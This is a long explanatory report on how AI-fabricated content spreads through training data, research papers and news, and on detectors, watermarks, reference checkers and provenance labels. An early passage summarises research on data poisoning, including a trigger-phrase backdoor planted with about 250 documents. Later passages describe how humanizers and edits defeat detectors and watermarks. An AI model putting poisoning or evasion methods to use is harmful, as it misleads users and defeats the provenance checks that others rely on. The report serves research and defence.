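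The corrupted models matched the clean ones on the public benchmarks that researchers routinely use to evaluate medical models. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports a similar result for GPT-4o after further training on false medical data. Such benchmarks mostly consist of exam-style questions from across medicine, so a model can learn falsehoods about one subject and still score well.

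Alber and colleagues had more success checking a model's answers. They compared the medical claims in its output with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease, and caught 91.9% of the harmful content. This kind of check works only for subjects already recorded in a database.

The experiment is a poor guide to the effect of accidental fabrications, for three reasons. According to NYU Langone, where the research took place, the falsehoods were deliberate and AI-generated, including a made-up study claiming that surgeons can safely open a skull without anaesthesia. The false articles also reinforced one another, whereas invented references from thousands of careless authors are mostly unrelated. Finally, the share of false text, 0.001%, is larger than it looks. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the size of Llama 3's, it would be 150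 million tokens, or 300,000 articles as long as those in the experiment.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* estimates that there were 146,932 fabricated references in research papers for 2025. If each is about 40 tokens long, they come to roughly 6 million tokens, one twenty-fifth of that dose, and they are scattered over many fields of research. This leaves out false statements on ordinary websites, which nobody has counted.

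However, the share of a corpus may not be the right measure. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models to produce gibberish in response to a particular trigger phrase. About 250 poisoned documents were enough for models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. No other document in the corpus showed how to respond to the trigger, so additional clean text did not weaken the association.

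An invented disease such as bixonimania resembles the trigger phrase, so the number of pages about it may matter more than their share of the corpus. Many accurate pages contradict a false claim about vaccines, so for that kind of claim the share is probably more important.

### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

Models have also picked up errors that nobody planted. The best-documented one is "vegetative electron microscopy", a meaningless phrase that has appeared in more than 20 scientific papers. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces it to two accidents. Software that digitized papers from the 1950s read straight across two columns and joined "vegetative" in one to "electron microscopy" in the other. The phrase then appeared in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, probably as a mistranslation of "scanning electron microscopy", a real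 technique, because the Persian words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot.

The researchers gave several models the beginning of passages from the original papers to see how they would continue. GPT-3 regularly produced the nonsense phrase, but the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error was still present in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers think the phrase most likely entered the models through Common Crawl, but they couldn't confirm this because the companies have not published their training corpora.

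This is better evidence of learning from a training corpus than the bixonimania answers, because the models were continuing a text rather than searching the web. It also shows that an error can persist through several generations of models. But scanning software and translators created the phrase, so this isn't evidence of a model learning another model's fabrication. The test also made the error easier to find. A model that completes a garbled passage with "vegetative electron microscopy" might never use the phrase when a student asks how to photograph a cell.

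### How often a model has to see a claim

Whether an accidental fabrication survives training probably depends most on how often it is repeated in the training data. Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, gave models the beginning of passages from their training data and counted how often they reproduced the rest word for word. The rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 10 copies to 100 added about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Larger models also memorised more.

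Models also tend to know a fact better when more training documents mention it, even if the wording varies. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of questions with around 10 such documents and more than 55% of those with around 10,000.

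The fictional consultant's reference to "Sleep Debt on Rotating Wards" appears in one report. If a developer trains a model on that report, the title appears once among trillions of tokens, and the model will most likely be unable to reproduce it. If 500 papers and websites copied the reference, the model would be much more likely to reproduce it. Developers delete duplicate pages before training, which removes extra copies of the report but not 500 different pages that cite the same non-existent article.

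Myakala and colleagues think their small model learned the statements about fictional entities despite the contamination because the corpus was so small that the model processed each one many times. The model had no way to detect that the entities did not exist.

These studies suggest that a model is unlikely to memorise a claim mentioned only once, though it could. Carlini and colleagues measured exact reproduction, but a model could learn the gist of a claim without being able to repeat the sentence. Larger models also need fewer repetitions, and developers now train far larger models than those in most of these experiments.

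Topaz and colleagues found little resemblance between the references that models invent and the fabricated ones already in print. This fits the argument, since most published fabrications probably appear only once, but some of the models may predate the fabrications. A better test would use only models trained after the fabrications were published, and would separate fabricated references printed once from those cited dozens of times. If repetition matters, the models should reproduce the frequently cited ones more often.

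### Better models on a more contaminated web

Models have improved greatly while AI-written text has spread. The decline in fabricated citations that Queen and Zou found, for example, came while the AI-written share of the web rose from almost nothing to about 24%. If contamination at these levels caused severe general damage, developers would have struggled to make models so much better at this and other tasks.

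This is still weak evidence about how much harm contamination does. Developers also used more computing power, better training methods and more carefully selected data, and models might have improved even faster on a cleaner web. Contamination also takes time to reach models. The figures from Visokay and colleagues imply that about 11% of pages contained AI-written text in January 2025, so a model with a knowledge cutoff then had access to a much cleaner web than today's. Because a training corpus usually combines many snapshots of the web, some of them older, the AI-written share of its web text was probably lower still.

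None of the training experiments described here isolates the damage from fabrications that were published by accident. Alber and colleagues planted theirs deliberately, He and colleagues measured the effects of synthetic reports as a whole, and Kang and colleagues did not check facts. To isolate this damage, researchers would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with documents known to contain such fabrications and one without, and then question both about the fabricated claims.

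General progress in models also doesn't rule out specific errors, because tests of general ability rarely detect them. Suppose a model learns 1,000 false claims from the web, and a test draws 500 questions at random from a pool of ten million, with one question in the pool for each false claim. The test would contain an average of 0.05 questions about the false claims, and about 95% of such tests would contain none. The model could score higher than its predecessor and still give a wrong answer to anyone who asks about one of those claims.

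## Tests of detectors, watermarks and reference checkers

Software can help check whether a model wrote a text, whether the text's sources exist, and whether those sources support its claims, but each check needs a different tool. An AI-text detector might correctly identify the fictional consultant's report on night shifts as AI-written, but it wouldn't show which statements were false. A reference checker would probably find that "Sleep Debt on Rotating Wards" doesn't exist. It would miss the misattributed citation of Okafor and Lind, which only a tool that compared the claim with the article's text could catch. None of these tools could reliably show that the ward manager in Leeds was invented.

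### How AI-text detectors work

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is. Models tend to choose likely words, so their writing is often more predictable than a person's, and its predictability varies less from sentence to sentence. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tests AI systems, the detector GPTZero relies on these two signals. Its competitors Pangram and Originality.ai are classifiers trained to distinguish human from AI writing using large collections of both.

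A detector typically gives each text a score between 0 and 1 and labels it AI-written if the score reaches a threshold. A higher threshold lowers the false-positive rate (the share of human texts the detector flags as AI) but raises the false-negative rate (the share of AI texts it misses).

A detector's error rate can depend heavily on the chosen threshold. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and on matching passages by four models. When they chose the best threshold for each genre, Originality.ai missed less than 5% of Claude Opus 4's passages in every genre. With a single threshold of 0.5, it missed 37%. The lower figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the thresholds using the same passages on which they measured the errors.

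Jabarian and Imas suggest that institutions decide how many false accusations they can tolerate, set each detector's threshold to stay within that limit, and then compare how much AI text the detectors miss. With a limit of 0.5%, only Pangram still caught nearly all the AI text. An open-source detector trained on GPT-2 output was useless because, even at its best thresholds, it flagged 31% to 78% of human passages, depending on the genre.

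### Error rates in newer tests

Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors on 495 passages that 99 authors had written before 2022. It also had three recent models imitate each author's style, using five of the author's passages as examples. The models then wrote on the same topics from plain prompts, such as "Write a short story about a lost dog".

In the largest test, *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) used 24 public datasets to test general-purpose models and Pangram, which employs one of the researchers. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, took 642 abstracts of published papers and had a model write new abstracts from the same papers.

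| Test | Detector | Human texts flagged as AI | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | Pangram | 0–0.8%, by genre | 0–2%, by genre and model |
| Jabarian and Imas | GPTZero | 0–2.4% | 0–7% |
| Epoch AI | Pangram | 0% | 0% with plain prompts, 10% with imitation |
| Epoch AI | GPTZero | 0% | 1% with plain prompts, 11% with imitation |
| Epoch AI | Originality.ai | 4% | Under 1% with plain prompts, 18% with imitation |
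| Desai and colleagues | Pangram | 0% | 3% |
| Desai and colleagues | Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.01% | 3% |
| Karr and colleagues | Pangram | 0% | 3% |
| Karr and colleagues | GPTZero | 0% | 15–16% |

The best detectors now rarely flag human writing. A detector that scores 0% in a test may still do so occasionally, because one that wrongly flags 0.6% of human passages would have about a 5% chance of making no errors on Epoch AI's 495 passages. The test by Desai and colleagues is stronger evidence, since Pangram made no errors on 9,687 English texts. By the same reasoning, Pangram's true error rate on texts of that kind is probably below about 0.03%.

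How much AI text detectors miss depends on its genre and language. The three detectors in Epoch AI's test missed 24% to 29% of AI-written passages imitating scientists, compared with 1% to 5% of those imitating fiction writers. Visokay and colleagues found that Binoculars, an open-source detector that measures how predictable text is, caught only 15% of the AI-written text in a multilingual test set.

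Detectors have had mixed results against "humanizers", programs that rewrite AI text to evade them. In 2025 Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram still caught nearly all long passages after one such program had rewritten them. But when Karr and colleagues ran abstracts through a different humanizer, Pangram and GPTZero each missed at least 96% of them. A verdict of "human" is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote the text if the author had a reason to hide AI use.

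Two good detectors can also disagree about the same texts. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) describes a comparison of GPTZero and Pangram on newspaper articles. Of 500 articles that Pangram had classed as AI, GPTZero classed 108 as human, but it disagreed with only 10 of the 500 that Pangram had classed as human. Nobody knew which articles AI had really written, but GPTZero missed more AI text than Pangram in most of the controlled tests, so many of the 108 may have been written by AI.

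### People and chatbots as detectors

People who use language models heavily can be as accurate as the best software at detecting AI-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, paid people to judge 300 non-fiction articles, half of them AI-written. The majority verdict of five people who often wrote with models was wrong about one article. Four people with little or no such experience did barely better than chance on a set of 60 articles. They caught 57% of the AI-written articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human-written ones, but were still confident in their answers.

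A single experienced reader is much less reliable than a panel. One of the five caught only 17% of the articles by o1-pro, then OpenAI's newest reasoning model. When the researchers prompted the model to sound human, that reader caught none of its articles. The test was also limited to models from 2024, whose favourite words were easier to recognise than those of later models.

General-purpose chatbots have only recently become good at detecting AI prose. In May 2026 the literary magazine Granta was widely mocked for asking Claude whether AI had written a prize-nominated story. The writer was later cleared of misconduct and won the prize. Desai and colleagues argue that Granta asked only a few months too early. On a sample of 860 documents, accuracy rose from 55% for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. The test used a carefully designed prompt, so an editor who asks casually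 may get a less reliable answer.

### Authorship and truth

Detectors are much worse at telling whether a model drafted a text or only edited it. Karr and colleagues had a model improve the wording of existing abstracts without seeing the papers. Pangram flagged 64% of the edited abstracts from 2013–2015 and 80% of those from 2023–2025, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. The prompt asked for better prose, not just corrected grammar, so these rates don't apply to light proofreading, but they show that someone whose abstract is flagged may have written the original paper without AI.

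Labels such as "mixed" don't solve this problem. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers counted both "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts as AI use.

Even a detector that always identified AI-written text correctly wouldn't show whether the text is true. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that about 89% of biomedical papers from December 2025 had AI assistance, while the Lancet audit found a fabricated reference in one in 277 papers in early 2026. Even if all the affected papers had AI assistance, they would be only about one in 250 assisted papers. The Lancet figure is a minimum, but a journal that rejected every AI-assisted paper would still reject far more sound papers than unsound ones.

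It would also miss some fabrications in text written by people. ChatGPT suggested the corrupted reference to Cabanac's preprint, and an author can paste such a reference into a paper they wrote themselves. Rosenbaum says he wrote his own book. If so, a detector that correctly labelled it human-written would not have flagged its 26 unreliable quotations.

### How a watermark gets into the words

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer builds into a model's choice of words. Unlike a detector, which looks for habits of style, a watermark check looks for a signal that the developer put there deliberately. Google DeepMind described its method, SynthID-Text, in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024). It has three parts:

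1. A generator combines a secret key with the preceding words to produce a number that looks random.
2. The model uses that number, instead of an ordinary random one, to choose among likely next words.
3. A scoring function later measures how well the words in a text match the choices that the key favours.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The next word could well be "overcast" or "grey", and the watermark's key determines which one the model picks. Different preceding words might lead to the other choice, so the model doesn't favour either word overall and readers notice nothing.

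A simplified version shows why length matters. Suppose the key gives every possible next word a score of 0 or 1, as if by tossing a coin. The scores in an unmarked text should average about 0.5. A watermarked model chooses words that score 1 more often, so its average might be 0.6. The average for an unmarked text of *n* words typically varies by about

0.5 / √*n*.

With 25 words, that is 0.1, and an unmarked text would reach 0.6 by chance about one time in five. With 400 words, it is 0.025, and the chance is below 1 in 20,000.

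OpenAI's figures for its own watermark, textGrain, also show that detection is less reliable on shorter passages. 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号*, reports that the detector caught about 95% of 400-token passages on psychology and about 80% of 200-token passages, at a target false-positive rate of 1%. A reference is only about 40 tokens long, so a watermark is very unlikely to show whether a model supplied it.

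### What watermarks miss

Editing weakens a watermark because it replaces words that were chosen partly using the watermark's key. It also changes the context that was used with the key to choose later words. In OpenAI's tests on 400-token passages, detection fell from 92% to 66% when synonyms replaced 10% of the words, and to 17% when they replaced 25%. A full rewrite removes the signal, as does translation by a person or a model without a watermark, since all the words are new.

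Factual text carries a weaker watermark because the model has fewer choices for the next word. Anthropic points out that only "Mathematica" is right after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia". *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) independently tested an open-source version of SynthID, which detected the watermark in only 20% of watermarked texts and gave an uncertain result for the rest.

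A developer's key finds only that developer's watermark, and many models have no watermark. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* listed a text watermark for Google's models but not for OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Those two companies announced theirs in August and October 2026, to comply with EU rules. Watermarks therefore can't help explain the Deloitte report or most other AI-drafted text already in print. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations, and the company initially offers its detector only to approved researchers and institutions.

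A watermark shows that a model was probably involved, but not how. Anthropic says its watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. If a journalist writes an accurate article in Polish and has Claude translate it, the English version carries the watermark because Claude chose every word. A quotation that the journalist invented and typed by hand would not carry it.

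### How a reference checker works

A reference checker ignores style and looks up what a text cites. Most follow roughly these steps:

1. The software extracts the reference list and splits each entry into authors, title, year, journal and identifier.
2. It searches for the work in several indexes, such as Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar.
3. It compares each field with the closest record it finds.
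4. It reports the reference as verified, mismatched or not found.
5. A person checks the doubtful ones.

In the consultant's report, a reference checker should mark "Sleep Debt on Rotating Wards" as not found. It should mark the real article credited to "Okafor, Brandt and Silva" as a mismatch, because the title matches a record but the authors don't.

Naddaf and Quill write that Nature's journalists did the last step by following the reference's link or identifier, then searching the web, and finally looking through the archives of the journal it named. The journalists still couldn't settle some cases, including articles supposedly published in regional journals in languages other than English.

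Each automated step can go wrong. Software may split a reference in the wrong place if it doesn't recognise the journal's format, and a real book may be missing from every index the software searches. In their July 2026 review, Badalova and Mayr tested five free checkers on three documents with 104 references, after verifying the references by hand. Thirty-three of the references were fabricated, unverifiable or wrong in some detail.

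| Checker | Bad references caught (of 33) | Good references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 (97%) | 36 (51%) |
| CheckIfExist | 31 (94%) | 34 (48%) |
| Hallucinator | 29 (88%) | 28 (39%) |
| HalRef | 24 (73%) | 53 (75%) |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 (55%) | 20 (28%) |

HalRef flagged good references slightly more often than bad ones, so its flags were not useful in this test. That may be because its developer designed it for papers in one conference's format. HalluCiteChecker searches only three indexes, all strongest in computing and related fields, which limits what it can verify. The test was small, and 26 of the 33 bad references came from a single document, so the ranking could easily change with other documents.

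These tools are more useful to authors than their error rates suggest. An author with 40 good references would have to look up about 11 flagged by HalluCiteChecker, or about 20 flagged by RefChecker. That's tedious but manageable, and RefChecker would probably find nearly all the bad references. But an editor who treated every flag as proof of fabrication would accuse almost every author.

### Why most flagged papers can be clean

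Even a far more accurate checker would raise many false alarms if few papers contain fabricated references. Suppose a checker catches 90% of affected papers and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. At the Lancet audit's rate of one affected paper in 277, a publisher checking 27,700 papers would have 100 affected ones. The checker would flag 90 of these, along with 276 of the 27,600 clean papers. Only about a quarter of the 366 flagged papers would contain a fabricated reference.

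In general, if a share *b* of papers is affected, and the checker flags a share *s* of affected papers and a share *f* of clean ones, then the share of flagged papers that are really affected is

*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

The result depends heavily on *b*. Alison Johnston rejected about a quarter of one month's submissions to her journal because of fake references. If a quarter of the papers are affected, the same checker is right about 97% of those it flags, so a flag on a submission to that journal would be much more likely to be correct than a flag on a typical published paper.

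Wrongly flagging no more than 1% of clean papers is also a demanding standard. If a checker wrongly flags 1% of good references, and its errors are independent, a clean paper with 40 references has a 33% chance of at least one false alarm. To keep that chance at 1%, the checker could wrongly flag only about one good reference in 4,000. The lowest rate of wrongly flagged good references in Badalova and Mayr's test was 28%.

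Checkers still save a lot of work. The publisher's staff would have to examine 366 papers by hand instead of 27,700. Naddaf and Quill report that GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations in submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026 and sent 9,000, or about 1.3%, for manual checking. The conference's chairs said that around 1,000 manuscripts contained flagged citations, and they rejected those in which they found hallucinated references.

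### Links to pages that never existed

Reference checkers can also work before publication, while a model is still writing. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether the web links in AI answers worked and looked up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classed a dead link as stale if the archive had a copy, meaning that the page had once existed, and as hallucinated if it did not.

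Across ten models and research agents, 5% to 18% of links were dead and 3% to 13% were hallucinated. Among the research agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports, Google's hallucinated 13.3% of its links and OpenAI's 3.5%. Rao and colleagues call their figures conservative, but the archive is incomplete, so some links counted as hallucinated may have led to real pages that it never saved.

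The researchers then gave three models urlhealth, a tool for testing links, and let them revise their answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The study also gives 1.8% for GPT-5.1's remaining hallucinated links, which is hard to reconcile with 0.6%, but either would be a large improvement. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the tool but kept proposing links that had already been flagged.

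For 10% to 20% of the final links, the tool couldn't tell whether the page existed, often because a website blocked automated visitors or required a subscription. When the researchers tried a sample of these links in a real browser, most of the pages existed. A more serious limitation is that the experiment measured only whether links worked, so a model could improve its score by replacing a dead link with a working link to an irrelevant page.

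### Whether the source supports the claim

To catch that kind of error, a tool must pick out the claim, obtain the text of the cited work, find the relevant passage and check whether it supports the claim. Fan and colleagues used a system that works this way to grade models' answers, and it agreed with human annotators 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the claim.

An accuracy of 88% would still leave people a lot of checking to do. In a report with 1,000 sourced claims, 100 of them unsupported, a tool that judged 88% of each kind correctly would flag 88 unsupported claims and 108 supported ones, so more than half of its flags would be false alarms. It would also miss 12 unsupported claims. The 88% figure comes from one system and a small sample, and other tools may do better or worse.

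A tool can also overlook evidence it has already retrieved, as models did in *Retrieved but Not Read*, and often it can't get the source. In one of the datasets used by Rao and colleagues, websites blocked automated access to between 6.6% and 17.0% of the cited links, depending on the model. Most of these sites belonged to academic publishers. Nearly all the pages existed, so a link checker can reasonably pass them, but a tool that compares claims with sources needs the full text. An abstract may be enough to show that Okafor and Lind timed nurses pressing a button, but it can't rule out a comment about medication errors elsewhere in the paper.

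Prose that cites no sources is even harder to check. The tool has to identify which sentences make factual claims, and then find evidence that the writer never named. If it finds none, the claim may be false, or it may be true but unrecorded online. A knowledge graph like the one Alber and colleagues used can help with established medical facts, but no database has a complete record of what ward managers in Leeds have said. To check the quotation, an editor would have to ask the writer for a name, a recording or notes.

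### Checking against polluted indexes

All these tools depend on reliable source material. Some indexes list works that don't exist; Google Scholar, for example, lists a nonexistent work when other papers cite it. A checker that accepts such an entry will wrongly confirm the reference. This error is most likely for the nonexistent works that authors have cited most often.

Reference checkers wrongly flag real works partly because indexes have gaps. Searching more indexes fills some of those gaps, but each extra index also gives a fabricated reference another chance to match something. Requiring a match in two indexes helps only if they don't copy from each other or from a shared source that contains fabrications.

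A checker can reduce the risk by looking for the work itself on the journal's site rather than relying on a listing. That would expose the datafication article attributed to Williamson, because the journal never published it. It wouldn't expose the Zenodo papers by "Elena Vasquez", who doesn't exist, because those papers have real identifiers and text that anyone can download.

Comparing claims with sources has the same weakness. Bixonimania is an invented disease, but before the journal Cureus retracted its article mentioning it, a writer could have cited that article for the statement that bixonimania is an emerging eye condition. A reference checker would have correctly found that the article existed, and a claim checker would have correctly found that it supported the statement.

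## Evidence on provenance labels and disclosure

Detectors and reference checkers examine a finished text, usually without any record of how it was written. A provenance label supplies that record. It can be a notice to readers, such as "written with AI" under a headline; an author's declaration, which a journal may print in the acknowledgments or keep in its submission system; or signed metadata, information that software stores in a file alongside the contents.

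### Signed metadata and copied text

The best-known standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. It works roughly like this:

1. Software that creates or edits a file writes a record of what it did, for example that a model generated an image.
2. It calculates a hash of the content, a short code that changes if anyone alters the content, and adds it to the record.
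3. It signs the record with a secret cryptographic key.
4. A reader's software checks the signature and recalculates the hash. If the hash doesn't match, someone has changed the content since the signing.

A valid signature on a provenance record shows whose software made the record and that the record has not been altered since, but not that the content is true. Anyone can also delete the record. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, notes that fact-checkers currently have to upload an image to each AI company's system to find out whether that system made it.

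Text loses its metadata even more easily, because people copy words without the file. If the fictional consultant issues the report on night shifts as a signed PDF and a journalist pastes two paragraphs into an article, the signature doesn't carry over. Metadata is also lost when a developer extracts the text of a web page for a training corpus.

AI companies that sign the EU's code of practice on AI labelling must put both signed metadata and a watermark into text in PDF, Word or HTML files, according to the law firm Orrick's guide *EU AI Act — Transparency Obligations for AI-Generated Content (Article 50)* (2026). Text in a chat window needs only a watermark, because it has no file to hold metadata. Text shorter than 200 tokens, such as a single fabricated reference from a chatbot, needs neither, because current watermarks don't work at that length.

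### The law in December 2026

The European Commission's *Article 50*, which gives the official text of that article of the EU's AI Act, requires companies that provide AI systems to mark what their systems generate in a form that machines can detect. Anyone who uses AI professionally to generate or manipulate text that informs the public "on matters of public interest" must tell readers that they used AI, unless an exemption applies.

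Both duties took effect on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 amendment to the Act, delayed only the marking duty, and only for systems already on the market. Their providers had until 2 December, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Publishers don't have to label text generated before August. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

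The code of practice, published in June 2026, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the part for providers. The European Commission's examples of signatories to the part for publishers include Getty Images, Lenovo and Lufthansa, but no newspaper or academic publisher.

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025. They require many AI services to add a visible notice to generated text and a hidden label to a file's metadata. A service may leave out the visible notice if a user asks and accepts responsibility for labelling the text. People who post AI-generated content must declare it. Online platforms must check uploaded files for hidden labels. They must add a warning if they find a label, if the user declares AI use, or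 if they detect other signs of it.

### The exemption for reviewed text

Much of the writing that contains AI fabrications may not need a visible label in the EU, even if a model drafted all of it. Text is exempt if someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it and either a person has reviewed it or an editor has controlled its content.

Non-binding guidelines from the European Commission (2026) interpret this exemption strictly. Reviewers must know the subject, examine the substance of the text and at least check its facts. Correcting the spelling, running an automated review or approving a text without engaging with its content is not enough. If someone uses AI to make substantive changes after the review, the exemption no longer applies. Readers must also be able to find out who is responsible for the text.

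South Africa's draft AI policy would probably have failed this test, since the responsible department had not examined the bibliography. Rosenbaum's book might have passed, because its editors questioned citations. The exemption depends on whether someone checked the text, and even a competent check can miss errors, as the editors' check did.

It is less clear how the exemption applies to research papers. The guidelines give academic peer review as an example of human review. But in the comparison of biology preprints with their published versions, most of the fabricated references were still there after publication. Either peer review often falls short of the required fact-checking, or a reviewer can meet the requirement without looking up most of the references. The guidelines set no minimum number of facts to check. News organisations that sign the code can rely on their existing editorial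 procedures, according to Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

Because of the exemption, a reader who sees no label can't tell whether a person wrote the text, an editor checked an AI draft or the publisher broke the law. But checking the facts does more for accuracy than adding a label, and the exemption gives publishers a reason to check. The exemption also removes only the visible notice, so AI companies still have to mark the output of their systems, whatever an editor does with it later.

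### How often writers disclose AI use

Two large studies compared estimates of AI use with what authors disclosed. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025, later published in PNAS) covered leading academic journals, and *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* covered online news.

| | Journals | Newspapers |
|---|---|---|
| Sample for estimating AI use | 5.2 million papers in 5,114 journals, January 2021 to June 2025 | 186,507 articles from 1,528 newspapers, June to September 2025 |
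| Detection method | Statistical estimate for groups of papers | Pangram, applied to each article |
| Estimated AI use | About 17% in early 2025 | 9.1% |
| Sample for disclosure | 75,172 full papers published since 2023 | 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper |
| Disclosed AI use | 76 (0.1%) | 7 (3.5%) |

The two disclosure rates are not directly comparable, because the 0.1% is a share of all papers and the 3.5% is a share of articles flagged as AI. For early 2025, when 0.43% of papers disclosed AI use, He and Bu estimated that one paper did so for every 40 that showed signs of it. That is 2.5%, close to the newspaper figure. (The 17% in the table is 40 times 0.43%.)

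The true gap in journals could be much larger. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that 52% of biomedical papers from 2024 had AI assistance. If that held across all fields, there would be about 120 assisted papers for every one that disclosed AI use. But He and Bu looked for disclosures only in the methods and acknowledgments sections. Some journals ask for a separate statement before the references, or for a note in the cover letter, so they probably missed some disclosures.

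Some authors who didn't disclose their AI use broke no rule, because some publishers don't require disclosure for "light editing". Alex Glynn, who documents undeclared AI use in research papers, told Bradford of The Scientist that this exception has no clear boundary and that publishers should drop it.

About 70% of the journals had an AI policy in January 2025, and nearly all of those policies required disclosure. AI use grew about as fast in journals with a policy as in those without one. This is weak evidence about whether the policies work, because most of them allow AI use and He and Bu didn't know when each journal had adopted its policy.

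A better test is whether the policies led more authors to disclose. He and Bu suggest that they may have, since the disclosure rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023. But two-thirds of the 76 papers that disclosed AI use appeared in journals with a policy, and about two-thirds of the journals had one. If the policies had much effect, journals with policies should have published a larger share of those papers. The comparison is rough, because these journals may publish more or fewer papers than the rest.

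Of the 200 newspapers in the disclosure sample, 186 had no public policy on AI use, 12 allowed it and two banned it. Several of the researchers work for Pangram, which makes the detector, but false alarms probably explain little of the result. The detector flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces published before ChatGPT. At that rate, about 1% of the flagged news articles would be human-written.

Reporters may also publish AI text without knowing it, in which case they can't disclose it. One article that Pangram classed as human-written contained an apparently AI-written quotation, which a source had probably supplied.

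The newspaper researchers also fact-checked 100 articles classed as AI-generated and 100 classed as human-written. They found at least one hallucinated claim, such as a fabricated quotation or a wrong statistic, in 41% of the AI group and 5% of the human group. A label would therefore have given readers a useful warning. However, AI use was more common at small local newspapers, so some of the difference may come from those newspapers having fewer editors.

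### What labels do to belief

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) tested whether readers use such a warning well. The researchers showed 16 headlines to 1,976 Americans. Half the headlines were true and half were false, and each half included some written by ChatGPT and some written by people. Depending on the group, AI labels appeared on all, some or none of the AI-written headlines, or incorrectly on some of the human-written ones. Another group saw false headlines labelled "false". Participants rated either how accurate the headlines were or how likely they would be to share them.

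The AI labels lowered ratings by 2.66 percentage points on average, compared with 9.33 points for the "false" labels. The drop was about the same for true headlines, false headlines, and human-written headlines mislabelled as AI. The labels made readers slightly more sceptical but no better at telling true headlines from false ones.

This looks purely harmful, partly because of the experiment's design. The AI headlines were true exactly as often as the human ones, so an AI label gave no information about accuracy, and any loss of belief in a true headline was a mistake. In the newspaper sample, AI-generated articles were about eight times as likely to contain a hallucinated claim. If that is typical, some extra scepticism is reasonable, and a drop of two or three points may be too small.

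In a second experiment, with 3,003 people in the United States and Britain, Altay and Gilardi varied the explanation of what "AI-generated" meant. Labels lowered ratings when participants got no explanation or read that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article. Labels had no significant effect when participants read that AI had only improved the wording, or had written a first draft from a journalist's sources. Readers who see a bare label apparently assume that AI did everything. But readers' comfort with AI first drafts may be misplaced, since many fabrications enter a text at that stage.

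*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) again found that a label lowered perceived accuracy but had limited wider effects, this time in a representative sample of British adults instead of volunteers from an online panel.

Altay and Gilardi also describe an earlier American study by Toff and Simon, in which readers trusted full news articles less when they carried an AI label. The effect shrank greatly when the researchers listed the sources the AI had used. But a list of fabricated references might reassure readers just as well, because few would look them up.

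### What labels do to persuasion

A label can change what readers think of a text without changing whether it convinces them. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans a message GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had written it, and told the rest nothing about the author.

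The messages raised support for the policies by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Almost everyone in the AI-label group believed the label, but their support rose about as much as that of people who saw no label. The difference was 0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96, so a large effect is unlikely. The labels also did not significantly change how accurate participants thought the message was or whether they would share it.

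The result on accuracy seems to conflict with the headline experiments, but the materials were very different. A headline gives readers little to judge besides its label, whereas these messages contained arguments and evidence. Calling the model an "expert" may also have offset some distrust. Other studies have found a penalty for AI labels, including one described in the review *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024). People in that study found arguments less persuasive with an AI label than with a human one, especially if the supposed human was an expert.

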